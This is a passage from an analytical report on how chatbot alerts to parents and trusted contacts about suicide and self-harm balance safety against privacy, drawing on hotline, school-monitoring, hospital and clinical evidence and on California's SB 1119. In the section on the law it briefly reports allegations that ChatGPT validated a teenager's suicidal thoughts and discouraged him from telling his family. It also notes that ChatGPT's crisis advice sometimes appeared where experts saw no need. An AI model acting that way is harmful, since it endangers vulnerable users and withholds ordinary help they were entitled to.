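The list can also cause needless worry. In the week of the sprained ankle, the father sees "substance use and recovery" although his son never mentioned it. In one of Meta's examples, a teenager asks how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him. The question appears under "Relationships", a topic that also includes couples, relationship struggles and self-identity. Meta warns parents that a listed topic does not mean the teenager raised everything under it, but this may not reassure a parent who is already suspicious.

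### When the label is the most private fact

A narrow label such as "suicide" leaves little doubt about the subject, but it may reveal what the person most wanted to hide.

Bits can also measure how much a label reveals, and rarer labels reveal more. If 40% of teenagers asked a health question in a given week, learning that a particular teenager did would provide only about 1.3 bits. In the previous section's example, the company sent 1,714 alerts per million users. Learning that one of those alerts was about a particular user provides about 9.2 bits, roughly as much as the results of nine coin tosses.

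Bits measure how surprising a disclosure is, not how much it could hurt someone. A question about an unusual vehicle might be just as rare as one about suicide, but few teenagers would mind their parents knowing they had asked about the vehicle.

The institute uses an invented example of a 16-year-old who hides her purging from her family. An email to her mother containing the words "disordered eating" would reveal her secret. A transcript would add details, some of them painful, but her mother would already know the main fact from the email.

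Adults may have similar reasons for secrecy. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for support. Most were already in treatment. The most common reason respondents gave for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. If such a person's sister receives a Trusted Contact message, she learns what he was trying to spare her. He chose her and enrolled himself, but he may have done so months earlier, when he was feeling better.

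When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, it said the message would tell the contact that "self-harm" had come up. Its current help page uses the word "suicide" instead, which gives the contact a clearer idea of the danger but also reveals more about the user.

Delivering the message in two steps can keep the label private. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes OpenAI's example of a notice about a ban for violence. The notice mentions only an "important update" about the child's account, and the parent clicks to learn more. A brother who glances at the phone would learn nothing about the ban, but the parent may mistake the notice for routine account mail and never open it.

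### What parents and experts ask for

The interview studies described earlier support a middle course: more context than a bare category, but not necessarily the conversation itself.

Yu and colleagues showed eight parents and 13 experts chats that young people had donated from Character.ai, a service on which users talk to AI characters. One participant suggested adding colour codes, such as "code purple", to the overview and risk level mentioned earlier, so that parents could judge severity at a glance. Participants also wanted advice on how to talk about the particular problem, rather than a general list of resources.

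Parents and experts disagreed about when to send an alert. One parent wanted an immediate text message if a child wrote anything suicidal, and another wanted to hear about even minor conversations. One expert would respond to a passing mention with a hotline number and involve parents if a pattern developed. A notice that mentions "a prompt" but not how often the subject has come up omits the information that expert would most want.

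Driscoll and colleagues used a language model to generate their simulated exchanges, and had four parents check them for realism before the interviews. The 12 they chose included a child trying to get around a school firewall and one asking for a harsh joke about a classmate. Parents differed in how much they wanted to see, but each tended to want about the same level of detail in every scenario. This suggests families could choose a level of detail once, when they set up the accounts. One parent was content with a weekly summary of certain topics and did not need to hear about a particular conversation immediately. Meta's list comes close to that, but its topics are much broader than the keywords this parent had in mind.

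Both studies record what people said they wanted, but neither tested whether a more detailed notice led parents to respond better or asked children what they would want their parents to see. The researchers in the second study also chose exchanges that looked mostly harmless, and what a parent wants to know about a firewall may be a poor guide to what she would need to know about a suicide threat.

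Ersoz and colleagues propose giving parents a clear list of the categories that lead to alerts. Parents would then know which topics the alerts do not cover, and the list would disclose nothing about any particular child. They also suggest letting parents see a short summary, with suggested follow-up, whenever a child sees a safety warning or a softened answer. This would probably produce far too many notices if the warnings were as cautious as ChatGPT's crisis advice, which the institute's testers sometimes received when experts saw no need for it.

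### Adding a time

An approximate time would help most parents with little loss of privacy. A precise time reveals more. If the conversation was equally likely to have taken place in any hour of the past three days, naming the hour provides about 6.2 bits of information, while naming only the day provides about 1.6. "Tuesday, 2.10 a.m." also reveals that the girl was awake then, and it would help her mother find the conversation on her daughter's phone.

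A rough time, such as "late on Tuesday", would usually be enough to decide what to do. If the concern built up over several conversations, the company could give a range, such as "between Sunday and Tuesday". It should use the time of the messages rather than the time of the review, because a parent needs to know how long ago her daughter wrote them.

### Stating how sure the company is

A percentage would be more precise than "may", but a company would struggle to calculate an accurate one because it rarely learns whether someone was in danger. The share of correct alerts also changes with the base rate, from 45% to 89% in the earlier example. Even an accurate figure would describe alerts in general, and a parent could easily mistake it for a diagnosis of her own child.

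A company could more easily report what its reviewer concluded. Meta alerts parents even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, so its reviewers could label each alert as clear or ambiguous. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 alerts, 60 are clear and 90% of those are correct, while 40 are ambiguous and 30% of those are correct. Without the label, a parent knows at best that 66 of the 100 alerts are correct, but the label would let her see whether hers is in the group that is nearly always right or the group that is usually wrong.

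Parents might ignore the ambiguous alerts, which in this example cover 12 of the 66 teenagers in real danger, or 18%. The company could reduce that risk by recommending the same first step, a conversation that day, for both kinds of alert.

A revised notice might read:

> Between Sunday and Tuesday, your daughter's messages to ChatGPT raised a serious concern about self-harm. A trained reviewer read the flagged messages and thought the concern was clear. We may still have misunderstood them. Please talk to her today, and call the emergency services if you think she is in immediate danger.

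This invented notice covers all six elements without quoting or paraphrasing anything she wrote. It also reveals that a stranger has read her messages. She may not know this, so the company should tell her too.

### Adding a reviewer's summary

A summary comes closest to what the parents in these studies asked for, but it can endanger the person it is meant to help. Another of the institute's invented teenagers, a 14-year-old, lives with an abusive father. She writes that he calls her "needy and a burden" and that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A reviewer who accurately summarised this for her linked parent would be telling her father what she had said about him.

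A checklist would be safer than free text. A reviewer could answer four fixed yes-or-no questions: whether the messages concern the user, whether the thoughts are current, whether they mention a plan, and whether the subject has come up before. The answers would disclose at most four bits beyond the category, while a written sentence could disclose much more. The checklist would also show the parent whether there is a pattern, which the experts wanted to know. It would still reveal a very private fact if the reviewer answered that the girl had a plan. The reviewer could also answer wrongly, for instance by mistaking dialogue from a school play for her own thoughts.

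### Releasing an excerpt with the user's consent

Before a conversation goes to reviewers, ChatGPT already tells an adult user that it may notify the trusted contact. It could then also offer to attach a few lines the user chooses. Someone who had been writing a story could show that immediately, and someone in real distress could tell the contact what had happened without having to raise the subject themselves.

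The people who most need help may be the least willing to agree to an alert. Varadarajan and colleagues found that preference for crisis escalation declined as participants' mental-health problems became more acute. They did not ask about sharing excerpts, and a person might accept an alert but refuse to share what they said, or the reverse. Still, the finding is a reason not to require the user's permission before sending an alert.

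Refusing to share an excerpt could also hint at what the user wanted to keep private. Suppose 70 of 100 alerts are correct, and 30% of users in danger agree to share an excerpt, compared with 80% of those who are safe. Of the 55 alerts without an excerpt, 49 (89%) would concern someone in danger, compared with 21 of the 45 (47%) with one. A contact who knew about the option could therefore treat a missing excerpt as a sign of danger. The company could weaken that inference by offering the choice only to some users, chosen at random, and never revealing who had been asked.

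Users could instead write a note when they enrol, before any crisis. It might ask the contact to phone rather than visit, or name a therapist to call. OpenAI already encourages users to discuss in advance how the contact could support them. The note could not explain what had later gone wrong, but the contact would have some guidance even if the user did not answer the phone.

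## How people act on a warning they cannot check

A parent who receives only the word "self-harm" has to decide how far to believe it before deciding what to do. There seems to be no published study of parents who received a real chatbot alert, and OpenAI launched Trusted Contact only in May 2026. The best evidence on how people use a bare label or score comes from outside AI chat, where hotline staff, school administrators, and hospital doctors and nurses receive them at work. These workers usually have training, colleagues and records that a parent lacks, although a parent knows the child far better.

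In interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents tended to rate a whole conversation as high-risk as soon as one worrying element appeared, such as a single mention of self-harm, even though they could read the rest. A parent who sees only the alert's category cannot use the conversation to check that first impression, and may have little else to check it against. One parent in *What Parents Can See* found encouragement towards suicide in their daughter's chat history, which an alert without the chat's content would not have shown.

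### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a computer-generated risk score, from 1 to 20, for most calls. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to examine whether workers followed wrong scores.

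For each child on a call, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The worker saw only the highest score. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The fault was in database queries that wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none.

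The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the worker saw and did. They excluded calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 cases from 2015 to 2017.

The workers used the scores. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after they got the tool, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

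They also noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often right, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly corrected for these only at the top of the scale. Even there, although they were trained and had plenty of other information, they investigated 57% of the cases that had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that had it.

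The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard because they are still a model's estimates, and some records had changed as the cases developed. But the pattern is hard to explain unless the workers were using something besides the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several explanations. The workers had heard the caller. They could also open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct, and had time to read them. They had learned the job before the score existed, and the researchers wonder whether newer staff would do as well. The researchers could not test these explanations separately because they were studying past decisions.

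Someone who receives an alert without the user's words cannot check it against what was said, but knowing the person can partly make up for that. In the earlier worked example, 71% of alerts were correct, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Suppose the mother has noticed that her daughter has stopped sleeping and seeing her friends, and that such changes are three times as common when an alert is correct as when it is false. The odds rise to about 7.3 to 1, or 88%. If she knows instead that her daughter is writing a play about a suicide, and this is ten times as common when an alert is false, the odds fall to about 1 to 4, or 20%. Both ratios are invented, and the calculation assumes the reviewer did not already know what the mother knows. A manager who barely knows the employee has no such information, so the estimate stays at 71%.

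### School alerts with and without the words

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle, which scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible danger. Unlike a parent who receives a ChatGPT alert, school staff can see what triggered the alert. Gaggle saves a screenshot with each one, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025).

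Staff still find that most alerts are mistaken, at least in the one district with good figures. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported the Associated Press's analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

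That is about six alerts every school day, roughly four of them non-issues. Staff struggled at first even though they could read the flagged text. In December 2023, the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reported that the superintendent and a board member said staff were overwhelmed because they had not had enough training.

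An administrator who can read what a student wrote can recognise a homework essay in seconds, but if the alert showed only "self-harm", she would have to speak to the student. At 20 minutes a conversation, six alerts a day would take two hours, including 80 minutes with students who had nothing wrong. She would probably start skipping some conversations, with no good way to choose which.

In Lawrence, the Gaggle software labelled photographs by students in a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' school accounts. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, administrators then called in nearly the whole class to explain the photographs, because the software gave them no further details.

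Security guards took one student out of class for questioning, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. She described the meeting as "very formal and very accusatory in the beginning". Administrators let her go after she said she had recently uploaded a photography portfolio. She later worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The school did not discipline any of the students it called in that day.

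Officials treated the students as suspects and asked them for an explanation because of the label alone. Some students could prove the mistake only because they had copies of the pictures on their own devices. An employee whose employer receives an alert that omits what she wrote may be in a similar position, and may also not know which message to produce in her defence.

Including the user's words in an alert also creates a privacy risk. When the Associated Press asked for records, school officials accidentally handed over links to screenshots of what students had written, not realising that anyone could open them without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after the first 72 hours. It says it needs to keep the links open until then because emergency contacts often receive alerts late at night on their phones. If the alerts had contained no student writing, the same mistake would not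 have exposed any.

Being able to read what the user said does not guarantee a sensible response either. In Tennessee, officers arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke to classmates, although anyone could have read the exchange around it. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Lurye does not report how many of those children were in danger. A lawyer told her that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

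It is unclear whether the monitoring saves lives. Lawrence officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Knight Institute, which has sued over school surveillance, cites the Associated Press's finding that no independent research has confirmed the industry's claims.

### Labels on hospital records

Hospitals use a less detailed kind of warning. After a patient assaults or threatens someone, staff can add a behavioural flag to the patient's electronic record so that colleagues are careful next time. *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* describes a health system where the flag appears as an icon and a pop-up notice when someone opens the record. The hospitals had no policy on what staff should do when they saw a flag, and no standard way to remove one.

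In *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record*, Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023) compared flagged patients with other patients at three emergency departments in Philadelphia. From 2017 to 2019, 683 of about 195,600 patients had a behavioral flag. Doctors ordered fewer laboratory tests, scans and medicines for flagged patients, who were also more likely to leave before a clinician saw them or against medical advice.

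Flags were more common among Black patients (4.0 per 1,000) than White patients (2.4 per 1,000). Among flagged patients, the median wait to see a clinician was 42 minutes for Black patients and 33 for White patients. Doctors ordered no laboratory tests in 43% of visits by flagged Black patients and 37% of visits by flagged White patients.

The study cannot show that seeing the flag led clinicians to give worse care. It did not compare the same patients before and after they received a flag. Flagged visits were also about three times as likely to fall in the least urgent category (9.8% against 3.0%), and people with minor complaints need fewer tests. The gap between Black and White flagged patients is similarly hard to interpret, because the two groups differed in the urgency of their complaints and the hospital they attended. The paper is also inconsistent on whether flagged visits were longer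 or shorter overall. Still, it gives good reason to worry that a label meant to protect staff could affect a patient's treatment.

The flags may not do much for safety either. In *Rehabilitation professionals’ perspectives and experiences with the use of technologies*, hospital staff in Ontario who worked with similar alerts thought they were ineffective at preventing violence, as were alarms and cameras. This finding is based on staff opinion rather than a measurement of assaults.

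Agarwal and colleagues propose that a team review each flag before it goes on the record, and that flags expire after a set time, such as a year. Expiry matters for chatbot alerts too, because a manager who files an alert email can find it years later, when nobody can check what prompted it.

### A flag that led to more care

The most encouraging evidence comes from REACH VET, a suicide-prevention programme at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans. Each month a model estimates patients' suicide risk from their medical records, and the programme identifies the 0.1% of patients at highest risk at each facility. A coordinator tells each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more help, such as a safety plan (a written guide to getting through a crisis).

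To measure the effect, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, could not simply compare patients before and after they were flagged. The model picks people out when they are doing badly, and many would have improved anyway. The researchers therefore made two further comparisons: with patients just below the cut-off, and with patients the model would have picked out in 2014 and 2015, before the programme began. For completed outpatient appointments, the average changes from the six months before to the six months after were:

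| | Top 0.1% | Patients just below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | +3.94 | +1.53 | +2.41 |
| Before the programme existed | +4.38 | +2.36 | +2.02 |

Subtracting 2.02 from 2.41 leaves 0.39 extra appointments per patient, or 0.31 after adjusting for age and sex.

The researchers found by the same method that flagged patients had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. In a simpler comparison, the programme raised the chance of a new safety plan by about eight percentage points among patients who had not had one in the past two years. The chance of a documented suicide attempt fell by about five percentage points after adjusting for age and sex, but by only two points before adjusting. The groups were also following slightly different trends before anyone was flagged, on every measure except appointments. The programme probably reduced attempts, but the size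 of the reduction is uncertain.

The REACH VET program has not measurably reduced deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* and found no association between the program and suicide. They estimated an 8% lower risk over two years, but the data were consistent with anything from 32% lower to 24% higher. Suicide is so rare, even in this group, that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

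The model is a poor predictor of suicide. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, its positive predictive value for death by suicide is 0.05%, or one correct flag in 2,000, and it misses 98.1% of suicide deaths. The programme can still do good because it responds to a flag by offering care, which may help someone who is struggling even if they would not have died.

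A parent could respond to a ChatGPT alert in a similar way, but the clinicians could also read the patient's record, and treating people at risk of suicide was already part of their work. They also had time to get used to the system. Between March 2017 and December 2018, the share of flagged patients whose care a clinician re-evaluated rose from 46% to 88%. Most parents will receive an alert once or twice, if ever, so they won't have time to get used to them.

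### Believing a warning too much or too little

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's warnings. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a false warning despite evidence against it. For example, a doctor might order an invasive test that the patient does not need. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning.

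A parent who takes the lack of an alert as reassurance could fail to act when they should. Ersoz and colleagues and the Youth AI Safety Institute both warned about this risk.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop listening to a system after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed research on both. People rely on a machine more when they are short of time or the task is complicated, and less when they have to account for their decisions. Seeing a system repeat the same mistake reduces their trust in it, but giving them some control over its output can restore that trust.

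Much of that research involved pilots, clinicians or people making forecasts, so it is only a rough guide to what a frightened parent would do. A mother who gets an alert at midnight is under time pressure and doesn't have to justify her response to anyone, and both conditions would make her more likely to believe it. If the first alert turned out to be about a short story, she might well dismiss the second.

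A parent who has received a false alert has some reason to doubt the next one, because a system's mistakes tend to concern the same people. Suppose that 100 families each receive an alert, and 20 of them have a teenager who often writes dark fiction. Alerts about these teenagers are correct only 20% of the time, while alerts about the other 80 are correct 85% of the time. Overall, 72 of the 100 alerts are correct, and 16 of the 28 false ones concern the fiction writers. If those 28 families all later receive a second alert, and the accuracy rates stay the same, about 48% of the second alerts will be correct.

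A mother whose first alert was false should trust the second one less, but it still has about an even chance of being right, which is too high to ignore. If she had seen the words the first time, she could have told whether the software had flagged fiction, which is likely to recur, or something her daughter is unlikely to write again. A company could recover some of this information by asking parents whether an alert was right and showing their answers to the reviewer who handles the next one. Asking them would also give parents a little of the control that seems to preserve trust. However, a parent's answer could be wrong, since a teenager may deny being in danger.

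People correct some kinds of error more readily than others. The hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in which Maryland judges handling violent crime cases tended to accept sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Each group may have been guarding against the mistake it feared most. For the hotline workers, that would have been leaving a child in danger, and a parent would probably feel the same. If so, people would be better at catching missed cases than false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert for a parent to judge.

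### When a graded warning changes the decision

The hotline used both a graded score and a yes-or-no label, and its workers did not treat either as an order. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. They cite experiments in which how much people relied on a system depended on how accurate they were told it was, so a stated level of confidence can change behaviour. Whether it should depends on what the recipient is deciding.

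Let *p* be the chance that an alert is correct, *B* the good done by acting when the danger is real, and *C* the harm done by acting when it is not. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If a mother values reaching her daughter in a crisis 50 times as much as avoiding an awkward evening, she should ask how her daughter is whenever the probability of a crisis (*p*) is above about 2%. Any plausible alert would put *p* above that level, so adding a grade to the alert would not change her decision.

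A trusted contact whose friend is not answering the phone has a harder choice, whether to call the emergency services or try someone else first. Suppose he counts a needless ambulance visit as a loss of 40 and a necessary one as a gain of 60. He should then call if *p*, the probability that the alert is correct, is above 40%. In the previous section's example, 60 of 100 alerts were "clear" and 90% of those were correct, while the other 40 were "ambiguous" and 30% of those were correct.

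Without grades, every contact in this position would put the chance of real danger at 66% and call, and 34 of the 100 calls would be needless. With grades, only the 60 contacts with clear alerts would call, and six of those calls would be needless. But 12 people in real danger would wait longer for help because their alerts were ambiguous.

A contact who valued a necessary visit at 200 would need only a 17% chance that a visit was necessary, so he would call in both cases and the grade would make no difference to him either. Grading is therefore most useful for responses with serious consequences, such as suspending an employee, where a recipient would act on a strong warning but not on a weak one.

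A grade can also be wrong, and a high-confidence grade could make people check less. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar concern about explanations. If the hotline's screen had shown the reasons for a score, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the explanation and not opened the records.

### Advice, or someone to call

The Veterans Health Administration has a second kind of flag, which clinicians add by hand when they think a patient is at high risk of suicide. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* lists the standards the agency uses to judge how its hospitals respond. They include a safety plan within a week, at least four mental-health visits in the first month, another visit in each of the next two months, and a case review after about three months. A clinician who sees this flag knows what should happen and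 when. The nurses who saw a behavioural flag had no such procedure, and each could respond as she thought best.

A fixed plan limits the damage from a recipient's first reaction. A parent who receives an alert could talk to the child that day, remove anything dangerous from the house, check again in a few days, and see a doctor if the worry continues. These steps are reasonable even if the alert is false. They would also suit the parents and experts Yu and colleagues interviewed, who wanted a notification to lead to a constructive conversation rather than a punishment.

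It is uncertain how much such a plan would help. McCarthy and colleagues could not tell which parts of REACH VET produced the improvements, and the programme's clinicians could offer treatment as well as advice. Staff tried to contact 86% of flagged patients in December 2018 and reached 71% of those, so even in an organised health system they did not reach about four in ten flagged patients.

Someone also has to be available to help. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Newsday, argued that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors. The same is true of a family facing a six-month wait for a therapist.

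A phone line could help more than written advice, because a trained counsellor can ask what the mother has noticed, help her choose her first words, and tell her when to stop talking and go to hospital. Counsellors on an ordinary helpline have not seen her daughter's messages either, so they could not tell her whether the alert was right. The company's own reviewer has seen them, and if the mother could ask the reviewer whether they might have been fiction, she could find out what she most needs to know without reading them herself.

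## Alerts to parents and the privacy of children

Doctors have long had to decide what to tell a teenager's parents, and researchers have studied how that decision affects what teenagers will say and whether they return for care. These findings are the closest thing to evidence on how parental alerts might change what teenagers tell a chatbot.

### What teenagers will say if a parent may find out

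*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student heard a recording of a visit to a doctor who either promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention it. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

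Among students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The promises had a larger effect on whether students would go back:

| What the doctor promised | Students who would return |
|---|---|
| Complete confidentiality | 72% (137 of 190) |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% (122 of 196) |
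| Nothing | 53% (93 of 175) |

A chatbot that alerts parents can honestly offer only the promise with exceptions. By these figures, that promise has about half the benefit of a complete one. But the groups were small, so the nine-point gap between a limited promise and none could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a slight drop to a gain of 19 points.

*Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002), by Reddy and colleagues, examined a much stricter rule, which would require clinics to tell parents about prescribed contraceptives. It surveyed girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family-planning clinics in Wisconsin about what they would do under that rule. According to a summary of the 950 responses by the Feminist Majority Foundation, an advocacy group, 59% said they would stop using all sexual-health services,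 delay tests or treatment for HIV and other infections, or give up certain services. But 99% said they would go on having sex. The rule would have led many girls to delay or give up care without changing the behaviour that made them need it. Similarly, a teenager who stops telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts will presumably still have them.

A larger survey, of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states, had less alarming results. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that about 60% said their parents already knew they used the clinic. Most said that if the clinic had to notify parents, they would keep coming or would use over-the-counter methods such as condoms. In *Confidentiality in health care*, an earlier survey of 1,295 high-school students, 58% said they had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, but only 25% said they would forgo care in some situations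 if their parents might find out.

All four studies recorded what teenagers said they would do, which may differ from what they do. The clinic surveys were also about a routine service, and a girl might accept an alert about a suicide threat more readily than one about a prescription. There seems to be no published study of whether teenagers confide less in a chatbot once they know it can alert a parent.

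The closest recent work on AI is a small study by Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*. They interviewed 13 parents and their children, aged 13 to 15, and had each pair imagine AI helpers for the home. The children wanted a say in how safety information reached their parents, and both generations wanted to keep talking to each other directly. The researchers therefore propose that an AI system ask for consent during a conversation and share only selected information. The sample is probably skewed towards families who get on well, because each pair had to be willing to spend two hours discussing privacy together.

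Whether teenagers' silence outweighs the benefit of alerts depends on how much good each alert does. Suppose 100 teenagers in serious danger would tell a chatbot about it if it never alerted anyone, and ten of them would get help through the helpline number it gave them. With alerts, the classifier and reviewers in the earlier worked example would notify the parents of 81 of the 100. If 30% of those alerts brought help to someone the helpline had not reached, about 34 teenagers would get help in total, and alerts would be worthwhile unless 71% of the teenagers stopped writing. If only 5% of alerts brought help, the total would be 14, and alerts would do more harm than good once 29% stopped writing. These figures are invented, but 29% is not far above the 25% of students who would sometimes forgo care. The calculation also leaves out any harm done by alerts that reach the wrong parent.

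### When the parent is the danger

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. The researchers wrote 12 messages based on documented harms to children, collected chatbot replies to each, and showed every participant two or three of the exchanges.

The replies often recommended talking to a parent, and several participants thought this could make things worse. One message came from a child without enough food. A participant explained that if a parent's addiction was the cause, the child would be telling someone in the middle of an addiction that they were failing as a parent. Another participant worried about a reply that suggested talking to a mother who might be abusing drugs. A third warned that telling parents about a teenage pregnancy could be "life-threatening"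 in some communities. The experts did not always agree. In one scenario, one participant thought sending the child to their mother could be very dangerous, while another endorsed this advice.

The participants were judging advice, which a child can ignore, but an alert gives the child no such choice. Cha and colleagues make this point about OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, warning that a guardian who monitors a user could be harming them. They suggest that chatbots could instead connect young people to crisis lines or youth charities.

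A disproportionate share of alerts may go to dangerous homes. Suppose 5% of teenagers with a linked account live with a parent who might hurt them over an alert, and that these teenagers are three times as likely as others to be in crisis. Then about 14% of correct alerts would go to a dangerous home. A reviewer could hold back some of these alerts, but only where the teenager's messages mention the danger. Some of the practitioners' comments suggest that many teenagers would not mention it. One practitioner said that young people often understate what is happening to protect themselves, and will "run away from" a label such as abuse.

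Research that recruits families through parents is likely to miss this group. Cha and colleagues note that when a study requires parental consent, the young people at highest risk are the least likely to take part. The interviews with parents described earlier have a similar limitation, since a violent father is unlikely to volunteer for a study of how he would respond to an alert.

### Apple's plan to notify parents

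Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced a safety feature for the Messages app on children's devices. Software on the device would check the photographs a child received or tried to send, blur any that seemed sexually explicit, and warn the child. Parents of children aged 12 or younger could also turn on notifications. The child would then see a second warning that opening or sending the picture would alert their parents. Users aged 13 to 17 would get the first warning, but Apple would not notify their parents.

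Because the check took place on the device, Apple would not see the photographs or learn about the notice. The child could also prevent the notice by not opening the picture. A teenager writing to ChatGPT has less control because she has already sent the message by the time the software detects a danger.

More than 90 civil-society groups objected in an open letter that month. They argued that Apple had assumed the "parent" account belonged to an adult with a healthy relationship with the child, when an abusive adult might control it. They thought gay and transgender children with unsympathetic parents were at particular risk. They also expected false alarms, because such software often mistakes art or health information for explicit material.

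Apple postponed the feature in September 2021, along with a separate, more controversial plan to check photos in its online storage for child sexual abuse material. It released the Messages feature that December, after removing the notices to parents. The child still saw a warning and could choose to message a trusted adult.

The case shows that a company can warn only the child and let the child decide whom to tell. Apple never sent notices to parents, so the case provides no evidence of how often they would have led to violence. Apple's solution would suit suicide alerts less well, because a teenager who is planning to end her life and tells no one may be in more immediate danger than a child who tells no one about an explicit picture.

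### What California's new law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. In the months before his death, ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. If it did, an alert might still have reached them.

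The law covers "companion chatbots", a term broad enough to include some general-purpose chatbots. It uses "operator" for any company that makes such a chatbot available to Californians, so OpenAI would be an operator even when it runs its own model. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027.

The rule on notifying parents changed a great deal over the summer. The June column below follows *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's 25 June version. The other column follows the final text published by CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks state legislation. The Assembly amended the bill between these versions, on 17 and 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

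| | Version of 25 June | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A substantial risk that the child may suffer a "covered harm" | The company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
| Duty | Notify a linked parent by default | Notify a linked parent, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both |
| Deadline | 12 hours | "As soon as practicable" |
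| Dangerous homes | No exception in the committee's summary | No notice if it risks a threat of serious harm to the child |
| Warning in advance | Tell the child that a parent may be notified | The same |
| Notice to the child at the time | None in the committee's summary | Tell the child that the parent is being notified |
| Contents of the parent's notice | None in the committee's summary | Not specified |

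The June version would have covered many more kinds of danger. Its "covered harms" included financial loss, unlawful discrimination and serious intrusions on privacy, as well as physical and psychological harm. But the harm had to result from using the chatbot, so the June version might not have covered a girl who was suicidal because of bullying at school. The final law applies whatever the cause.

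Industry groups had objected to the breadth of the June version. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the definition of psychological harm was nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in age and resilience. TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that the rule overlapped with an existing duty to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The final trigger is easier to apply, but it leaves out dangers such as disordered eating, which OpenAI already alerts parents about.

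The most important change is that a company no longer has to notify the parent. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) also read the final text as allowing a company to comply either by alerting a linked parent or by connecting the child directly to 988, the American suicide and crisis line, or to a similar service. But Senator Steve Padilla's office, in *A Victory for Children*, described the bill as "requiring notice to a parent" when a threat is credible and imminent. A parent who relied on that description could expect an alert that the law does not guarantee.

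The law may even make the crisis line more attractive to companies. A child who suffers actual harm because a company broke the crisis rules can sue, and prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Notifying a violent parent could lead to such a claim, while a button that connects the child to 988 carries no such risk. OpenAI and Meta already notify parents without being legally required to, but a smaller company might offer only the button.

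### How the exception for dangerous homes would work

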